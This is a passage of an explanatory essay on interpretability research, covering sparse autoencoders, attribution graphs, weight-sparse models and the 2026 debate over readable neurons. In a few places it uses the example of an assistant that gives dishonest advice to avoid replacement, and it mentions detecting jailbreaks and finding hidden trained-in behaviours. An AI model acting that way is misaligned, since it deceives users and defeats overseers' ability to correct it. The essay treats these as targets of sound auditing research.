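The encoder first computes a strength $z_i$ for each of the $n$ features. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of learned weights, the two $b$ terms are learned constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so most features can be switched off. The decoder then multiplies each feature's strength by its direction $d_i$ and adds everything up to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. There are usually many more features than numbers in $x$.

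Training adjusts all the weights and directions to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_n)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and the researchers choose $\lambda$ to set its weight. They also fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could nearly eliminate the penalty by making the directions very long and the strengths very small.

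The penalty does more than keep explanations short. Suppose that $x$ has only two numbers and equals $(3, 4)$. There are at least two ways to rebuild it exactly:

$$3 \times (1, 0) + 4 \times (0, 1) = (3, 4) = 5 \times (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

Both have zero error, but the first has a penalty of $7\lambda$ and the second a penalty of $5\lambda$, so training favours the second. Suppose the model represents French along the first axis and legal language along the second, and later layers use the two separately. The SAE would still tend to learn a single feature for French legal language. The combined feature can lower the penalty even when the mixture is different. An activation of $(4, 3)$ has a penalty of $7\lambda$ with the two separate features, but only $5.5\lambda$ with 3.75 units of the combined feature and 1.75 of French.

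An SAE has a limited number of features, so in training a combination gets its own feature only if it occurs often. If researchers add more features, more combinations can get their own. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE that used one feature at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a direction for each, but would explain nothing.

The choice of parts therefore depends partly on the method. But the example is an argument against this particular method, because the right description could be found by testing how each component affects the output. If changing only the French component affects the output's language, and changing only the legal component affects its subject, then the two-part description is better. An ordinary SAE is trained only on activations from one place in the model, and its loss does not measure how the rest of the model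 uses them.

The penalty also shrinks every feature's strength. If a feature's true strength is 5, the loss is lowest at $5 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the SAE would give it a strength of 4.5. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and kept only the $k$ strongest features for each token, a design known as TopK. With $k = 1$, only the combined feature can rebuild $(3, 4)$, but with $k = 2$ both descriptions are allowed and have the same loss.

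After training, someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually from the text that activates it, and the lesson from BERT applies again. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored high on an automated test because the test mostly checked that a label covered the cases where the feature activated, and hardly penalised it for covering others.

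### What the reconstructions lose

If an SAE captured everything that mattered, replacing the real activations with its reconstructions would not change the model's behavior. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from a single layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model, using 40 billion tokens. When they substituted the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent as much computing power. Prediction improves slowly as computing power grows, so this doesn't mean GPT-4 lost 90 percent of its ability, but it is still a large loss for a change at one layer.

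Earlier researchers had compared reconstructions with the result of setting the activations to zero, and on that scale the same GPT-4 SAE recovers 98.2 percent of the performance. But zeroing a layer damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure, so Gao and colleagues preferred the comparison with computing power.

Larger SAEs had smaller errors, and the improvement followed a smooth curve. The curve fitted the data much better when it included a constant error that would remain however large the SAE became. Gao and colleagues suggest that this error might be unstructured noise or some other kind of structure in the activations. If it is structure that matters to the model's behaviour, that would be evidence against any attempt to describe activations as a short sum of directions, not just against this SAE. But the constant comes from extrapolating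 a curve, and nobody knows what it consists of. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced every MLP in a small 18-layer model with a total of 10 million learned features. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on 50 percent of test cases. They left out cases where the original was wrong or more than 80 percent confident, so the test was harder than ordinary text. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, they trained 30 million features and reached a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, compared with about 11.5 percent for the small model. These results aren't directly comparable with the GPT-4 one, because errors build up when every layer contains a replacement, but they show that a lot was still unexplained in 2025.

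Most of this counts against particular SAEs, since better training and longer lists of features reduced the error. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by researchers who tested SAEs as aids to classification, argues that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to an SAE's usefulness.

### Different runs, different features

Olah's hope of listing all of a model's features depends on there being a definite list and on SAEs finding it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training SAEs twice on the same model, with the same data in the same order. They changed only the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights.

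Two SAEs may store the same features in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one with a feature in the other to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when they compared encoder directions as when they compared decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times (1 means the directions are identical). On Pythia 160M, a small open model, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42 percent of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30 percent.

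Some of the unshared features were meaningful, though shared ones were easier to interpret on average. The SAE from one run on Pythia had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated test rated its description as quite accurate. The nearest feature in the other run responded to characters embedded in longer words, so someone with only the second SAE would not have known that the first feature existed.

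In these experiments, larger SAEs overlapped less than smaller ones. They should have overlapped more if a model has many more real features than an SAE can hold and each run finds a different selection, because larger SAEs would cover more of the full set. Even with nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, and that there may be many such ways.

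Part of the disagreement is specific to the SAE design. SAEs with the sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and longer training increased the overlap. Earlier researchers had reported that small SAEs of the older kind on GPT-2 shared more than 90 percent of their features. But agreement doesn't prove that the features are correct. In the French law example, every run could produce the same combined feature, and all of them would misrepresent how the model uses it.

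This result is the strongest evidence against the idea of an inventory. Decomposing a model may still be possible, because two different descriptions can both be accurate, just as you can describe a town by its streets or by its postcodes. But if a company searched one SAE's features for signs that its assistant was trying to avoid replacement and found none, it couldn't conclude that the assistant had no such goal, because an SAE trained with a different seed might have revealed one.

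### Looking for harmful intent

Even an incomplete set of features might be good enough for practical work. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this. They tried to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose, including prompts that contained a jailbreak (text designed to get round a model's refusals). They used Gemma 2 9B, a small open Google model, and compared SAE features with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results.

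They trained both on 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests with jailbreaks added, and others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The important test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that hadn't appeared in training. The team expected the SAE to do well on this test because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be harder to mislead than one that can use every accidental pattern in thousands of activations.

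Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier based on the best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One based on about 20 features could, and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAE did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, which the team then removed. Because of these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

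Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tested whether relying on a few concepts makes a classifier more robust, rather than testing SAEs themselves. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, he argued, a classifier limited to a few of them might not do better on unfamiliar prompts. Nanda replied that many disappointments together had changed his mind, and that a gap this large still suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concept. Another commenter pointed out that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the one in the labels, which would give a probe trained on the labels an unfair advantage.

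Marks's objection is reasonable for the tests that used one feature or 20, but it doesn't explain another result. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, with no limit on how many features it could use, and this probe too was significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the real activations. So the SAE's reconstruction had lost information relevant to harmful intent. This is evidence against the SAE, but not against looking inside models in general, because the winning method also read the model's activations. It is also weak evidence about decomposition in general, since a linear probe doesn't decompose the activations but finds a single direction for a concept someone has chosen.

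### Tracing the computation on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues developed attribution graphs to show how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't explain. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence one another on a single prompt. To build one, they first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the MLPs' computation instead of copying the activations at one place. Each of its features reads the running total at one layer and helps to predict what the MLPs in that layer and all later layers will add. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a "replacement model" made of features instead of neurons.

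The replacement model makes mistakes, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. Wherever its output differs from the real MLP's output, they add the difference back as an "error node". They also copy the attention patterns, which determine which tokens each head reads from, out of the original model and hold them fixed. The corrected version now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Each feature's input is also now a simple sum of contributions, one from each earlier node. The contribution from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

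$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. To use invented numbers, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$ from a "Texas" feature, $1 \times 0.7 = 0.7$ from a "capital" feature and 0.5 from an error node. The total would be 3, and a sixth of it would have no explanation.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program therefore removes the nodes that have little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

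The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. Lindsey and colleagues tested such hypotheses on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had the two steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. If the real model worked this way, suppressing the "Dallas" features should weaken the "Texas" features but not the features for naming a capital, and this is what happened. When the researchers instead suppressed the "Texas" features and turned on "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

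That is a strong test, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to produce the capital of California. But the graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a memorised shortcut operates alongside the two-step reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like this on almost every prompt they studied.

The researchers chose this example because the method worked on it. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. When the method works, a trained researcher can usually get the overall picture within an hour or two, though checking it takes longer. The Chinchilla analysis took months. This comparison leaves out the cost of training the transcoder.

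Error nodes are one of several causes of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitalization. The model refused, but they couldn't trace why because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text, so it was least informative on the kind of strange input that a safety investigator would most want to understand.

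Another cause is that the method holds attention fixed. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph attributes this answer to features on the letter B, which is true but useless, because it doesn't explain how attention picked out that option. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features, so this gap was a limitation of the first version of the method, not of decomposition.

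The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders had narrower features. The French law example would lead you to expect this narrowness, which makes the graphs larger than they might otherwise need to be.

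The replacement model could also reach the right answer by a different route from the original model, since more than one circuit can produce the same behaviour. To check, the researchers made the same small changes in both models and compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers. The simplified explanations may therefore be right about a particular step, especially one that has passed a test like the California swap, while the graph as a whole is unfaithful to the original model.

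Lindsey and colleagues say that their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses, and that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe it faithfully. Of all the results with learned features, this one best supports the complexity thesis. The strength of that support is uncertain because some of the graph's size comes from narrow features, which are a fault of the transcoder. But parallel routes appeared in the real model's responses to interventions as well as in the graphs, and a better set of features wouldn't remove them.

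### Training models that come apart more easily

All of these methods try to untangle a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make models less tangled during training. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron could connect to only a few others.

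To see whether this helped, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model had to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task when everything outside the circuit was held at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that were equally good at predicting code. The circuits were also necessary, since performance on a task collapsed when the team disabled its circuit and left the rest of the network alone.

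The cleanest circuit predicts whether quoted text should close with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it. Its 12 nodes and 9 connections are enough for near-perfect performance. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second signal to the current position, where it raises the probability of the matching mark. The same parts have other connections, 41 in all, so even here they aren't used only for this task.

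A second circuit led to a prediction that would have been hard to make by testing alone. The circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head measures how deeply nested the list is by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. But this average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one open bracket in 10 tokens. The team predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, although nobody had traced their circuits.

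So decomposition can work down to individual weights, at least for simple tasks in small models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also supports this, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the complexity thesis, which holds that anything a network learns must be spread over countless weak connections.

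Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the network larger improves both, but the team hasn't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. This strengthens the sceptics' case, because ordinary models may be efficient partly because of their tangled structure. If so, companies will keep deploying tangled models even though cleaner ones are possible.

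It is also unclear whether clean circuits exist for harder tasks. The circuit for brackets was already much messier than the one for quotation marks. Its components had about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, including some that the team had left out of its simplified account. On more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work. Gao and colleagues accept that very capable models might do some things in ways that have no simple description, which would limit what any decomposition could achieve.

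To get some use out of sparse models without all their drawbacks, the team trained them alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations at each layer. In one test, they gave the dense model code with an opening double quotation mark, found the sparse model's node for the type of mark, and changed its value to the one for a single mark. When they translated this change back into the dense model, it became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense model with four layers, which is tiny by current standards. For the largest models, Gao and colleagues suggest building a bridged sparse model for one narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusals, and not trying to explain the rest.

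## The 2026 claim that individual neurons are readable after all

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), transcoders and weight-sparse training are all based on the assumption that an ordinary model's neurons are too tangled to read one at a time. Nick Cammarata helped establish that view, but retracted it in a long, informal essay in October 2026. He now thinks that most neurons in modern models have one recognisable function, so researchers can study a network directly instead of untangling it first. If he is right, this would also avoid the problem that SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds can produce different features, because a model's neurons are the same for everyone who studies it.

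Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools to other businesses. Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), a podcast episode with two Goodfire staff members, puts the company's latest funding round at $150 million and its valuation at $1.25 billion. Goodfire benefits from news that models are readable, so evidence from outside the company deserves extra weight.

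### The neuron for cats and cars

The neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars was in InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve circuit. Nobody could see what cats and cars had in common, and superposition explained the pairing well because one patch of a photograph rarely contains both.

Cammarata compares the supposed result to a knot that researchers would have to undo completely before they could study any of it. If the network paired things only because they didn't interfere, it could have paired cats with teapots almost as easily, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from the actual pairing.

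According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article on the essay, Cammarata now believes that the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. If so, it should also respond to Vs on other objects, which would not be expected of a neuron that stores two unrelated features.

His reanalysis of a second example is more persuasive. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. A stored feature that nothing retrieves is useless to the network, so the circuit can't be an example of superposition as the theory describes it. He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure.

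Polysemantic neurons were always weaker evidence for superposition than they seemed. Suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features to represent, French as $(0.7,\ 0.7)$ and baseball as $(0.7,\ -0.7)$. The layer has room for both features and they don't interfere, yet the first neuron responds equally to both. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

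But the example is also awkward for Cammarata, because that layer has no superposition and its neurons are still unreadable. So he needs to show that real neurons are readable as well as discredit the old evidence.

### How a neuron comes to look mixed

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron expands during training from patterns it already detects to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think the spelling fragment and the phrase about home repairs were unrelated, though each step would seem reasonable to someone who had watched it develop.

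He also retrained InceptionV1, in which almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added later architectural improvements invented to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in the new version. Because the model's size didn't change, this is good evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't make the original hard to interpret.

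Next he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones are the most important test, since they have the least room and superposition should affect them most. Cammarata found their neurons readable too. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. With less room, the network used broader categories instead of combining unrelated ones in one neuron.

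Image classifiers are a favourable case, however, because unlike language models, they learn to sort inputs into categories that people have already named. InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs into a thousand such categories, so its last layer mostly needs concepts that people already have.

### Counting the readable neurons

For language models, the essay's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately because they can do different jobs. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7 percent have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the other 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI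 found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Much of that difference could come from where researchers set the thresholds. Qwen3-32B has a neuron for Donald Trump that also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people associated with him. A *Titanic* neuron activates weakly for other sea voyages and the steam engines of the period. Counting weak activations as well as strong ones makes each neuron cover several subjects instead of one. Cammarata acknowledges this, warns against treating any single score as precise, and says he kept the figure because early readers felt lost without one.

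The result also depends on the person judging. Cammarata's software at first reported that the *Titanic* neuron also did unrelated jobs. When his team looked closer, the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which the software had missed because it only examined the preceding text. The correction seems right, but people are good at finding connections, and a rater who keeps looking until two uses of a neuron seem related will usually succeed. A stricter test would mix real neurons with artificial ones, made by combining the uses of two different neurons, and see whether raters could tell them apart.

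*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, explains why researchers can disagree about the same neuron. "Monosemantic", the opposite of polysemantic, might mean that a neuron responds to similar inputs, that it reliably detects one concept, that a short description fits it, that it has a single causal role, or that it can't be split further. A neuron can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel responds to inputs that have little in common, but it has the same effect each time.

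### Goodfire's companion paper

Three weeks after the essay, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a more systematic study of a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The team listed three ways neurons might have proved hopeless to study: they might rarely have identifiable roles, they might respond to too wide a range of inputs for any short description, or it might be hard to describe them precisely enough to predict their activations.

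For every token, the team set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent. So on any one token, most of those neurons contribute little, and a researcher can reasonably start with the strongest. inneratom-ai points out that the team left untouched the one expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. But inneratom-ai also found that if all the active neurons are ranked together, the model can keep just 12 percent for the same rise in loss, so this criticism changes the number more than the conclusion.

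To find out what neurons do, the team traced which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tracing these connections gives better evidence than listing the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly, because it also shows how the rest of the network uses the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

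AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron in ordinary language, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** Another model read a description and judged whether the neuron would activate on a given passage. It was 95 percent accurate when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. When the team put back activations guessed from the description, they recovered 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. This result covers strong activations only.
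- **Writing new text.** The descriptions were good enough for writing passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is easy. The description "Colorado" is enough to tell a passage about Denver from a random one, but might not be enough to tell it from a passage about Utah. The simulation result is more informative because it requires predicting the right activation on each token. The written passages are also impressive, although a description could be good enough to activate a neuron and still leave out other things that activate it.

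In the BERT study, annotators saw patterns in random directions as often as in neurons, so a good description of a neuron doesn't prove that neurons are special. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines to address this problem. Transluce, a non-profit AI research laboratory, also made an independent comparison.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should score "are" higher than "is". They chose the most influential units, held everything else at its average activation, and measured how much of the difference in scores remained. They did this once with neurons as the units and once with the numbers the MLP adds to the running total. Those numbers are mixtures of the neurons' activations, so they describe the same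 computation in different coordinates. The circuits made of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than those made of MLP outputs.

The likely reason is that an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons, rather than mixtures of them, the natural units of its computation. With a better method for measuring influence, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the preference, and disabling them removed nearly all of it. SAE features did no better. This result predates Cammarata's essay and supports one of his main claims.

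### What a neuron adds

Most earlier studies judged a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Shone, an Anthropic fellow, and Dunlap, also at Anthropic, looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output. For this they used the J-lens, a tool for reading vectors inside a model. They also switched neurons off and moved the neurons' outputs to other layers.

The toy example of superposition, with three features in two neurons, shows why this is a good test. When the text is about baseball, the first neuron's activation is −0.5, which adds +0.25 to both the check for baseball and the check for tax law. Only the second neuron cancels the mistaken addition to tax law. So in a network that relies on superposition, a neuron should regularly add to the checks for two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

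They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a researcher doesn't need a new dictionary for each layer. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

This is strong evidence that individual neurons seldom add arbitrary mixtures, but it doesn't settle whether an auditor can use them to find problems. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested that separately. Neurons selected to detect harmful text did so better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as directions found by training. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model, partly because the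 auditor could compare each neuron with the same neuron in the original version. This comparison is straightforward with neurons but harder with SAE features, which might differ between the two models only because the SAEs differ.

### Where superposition may remain

Even if superposition is rare in neurons, it could be common in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, nearly 459,000 in all. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual stream, which has only 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 of these vectors can be mutually orthogonal. Many neurons may add the same few thousand features, so these counts don't prove superposition, but there is clearly pressure for features to share dimensions.

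In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the running total but not in the neurons. She argues that the running total needs compression far more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference. She also points to a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components and found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons.

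Some theory supports her worry about noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, covers how wide a layer must be for its features to remain readable. If the features are decoded by a single linear map, which can only take weighted sums, the width must grow nearly with the square of the number of features active at once, so doubling that number requires almost four times the width. More elaborate decoding needs much less width, but a neuron's input is just one weighted sum.

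This limits how many of the older tools Cammarata's argument makes redundant. Probes and most SAEs read the running total, so their users may still have to deal with overlapping features even if every neuron turns out to be readable. According to the review, researchers have also used superposition to explain, among other things, why larger models perform better and why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. Reinterpreting a few neurons in InceptionV1 doesn't affect those explanations.

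### Whether larger models are easier to read

If superposition came from a shortage of neurons, larger models might be easier to read, because fewer features would have to share a neuron. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine image models, the largest with 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. They showed volunteers nine images that strongly activated a unit (a neuron or the equivalent) and nine that activated it least. The volunteers then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Across 767 units and more than 130,000 responses, they were right roughly 80 percent of the time when the examples were photographs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

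Neither larger models nor larger training sets raised the score. None of the nine models beat GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of them, and the newest designs did slightly worse. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, so this result seems to directly contradict Cammarata's claim that later architectural improvements made networks far more readable.

Part of the conflict may come from which units the researchers tested. In several of the newer models, they sampled units from points where a block's output joins the running total, which is where Linsefors would expect superposition. But in the vision transformers they sampled only MLP units, which were no easier to read. The volunteers also saw just 18 pictures, while Cammarata spent months examining circuits. There is also less disagreement about size than it seems, because Cammarata found his networks readable at every size, not more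 readable as they grew.

The results of a harder version of the test are more worrying. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme images with ones around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, people's accuracy fell sharply. Goodfire's team found that neurons in their language model have most of their influence above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If language models resembled these image models, people could no longer reliably tell what activates a neuron well within the range where it has most of its influence, but nobody has run the same test on both kinds of model.

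*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides other evidence against relying on individual neurons. It finds that in AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, single neurons make worse explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This is compatible with Cammarata's view that early architectures were unusually messy, but it means that neurons aren't guaranteed to be readable.

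The best evidence on how size affects language models comes from inneratom-ai's tests of 23 open models. In all four families of dense models, the pattern in Gemma 3 held, with larger models needing a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The table shows how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
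|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The increase was only about a fifth to a third of the increase in parameters, which is mildly encouraging. But inneratom-ai measured how many neurons matter, not whether anyone can read them, and it plans a labelling study to test the 90 percent claim. In mixture-of-experts models, the router sends each expert a particular kind of token, so the expert's neurons may look specialised only because they never receive anything else. When inneratom-ai sorted tokens in two such models with an ordinary clustering program instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. It is unknown whether this applies to the model Goodfire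 tested.

### From readable neurons to a readable model

Researchers outside Goodfire were less impressed than the essay's many admirers. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata conceded that some people had taken his claims too far, that he was not offering a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

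Potts's charge that the claim was a hunch was fair in October, when the evidence from language models consisted of preliminary audits. The November studies answer much of that charge, but his other objection still stands. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be right, because they refer to different things. A researcher could know what nearly every neuron represents and still not understand how the neurons work together.

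Being able to read individual neurons isn't enough to make a whole model readable, partly because there are so many of them. If each of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token had a perfect ten-word description, the descriptions would run to nearly three million words. If 3 percent of those neurons could not be described, as in the Qwen3-32B audit, more than 8,000 would remain unexplained on every token, and an investigator looking for a rare, dangerous behaviour couldn't assume that those were harmless.

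Arora and colleagues met the same difficulty on a much smaller scale. They traced how Llama names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 influential neurons. They sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected, and manipulating five of the six groups changed the answer. They largely reproduced Anthropic's result without training a transcoder. But the six groups omit 234 of the 257 influential neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

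The connections between neurons are a bigger problem than the neurons themselves. Subject-verb agreement is one of the simplest things a language model does, yet Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to recover a little over 80 percent of the model's preference. A complete set of neuron descriptions would leave all of those connections unexplained. Grouping neurons that work together might make the problem much smaller, but researchers would then be explaining groups they had chosen instead of individual neurons.

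Combinations can also behave in ways that the parts don't suggest. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, studied steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. He trained two vectors that each steered a common language model towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. He was looking for such a pair, so his result doesn't mean that ordinary combinations behave this way. But someone who had tested each vector separately would have labelled both correctly and still mispredicted their combined effect.

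## Whether explanations of single cases add up to claims about every input

A company that deploys the suspect assistant would like to promise that the assistant will never give dishonest advice to avoid being replaced. That promise covers every input the model could receive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are $100{,}000^{1000} = 10^{5000}$ possible 1,000-word prompts, so tests can't cover a meaningful share of them.

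Most of those prompts are gibberish, and testers could aim for a weaker claim about the prompts people actually send. Suppose they draw a million of these at random and the model fails on none. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $N$ clean tests in a row is $(1-p)^N$. This falls to 5 percent when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

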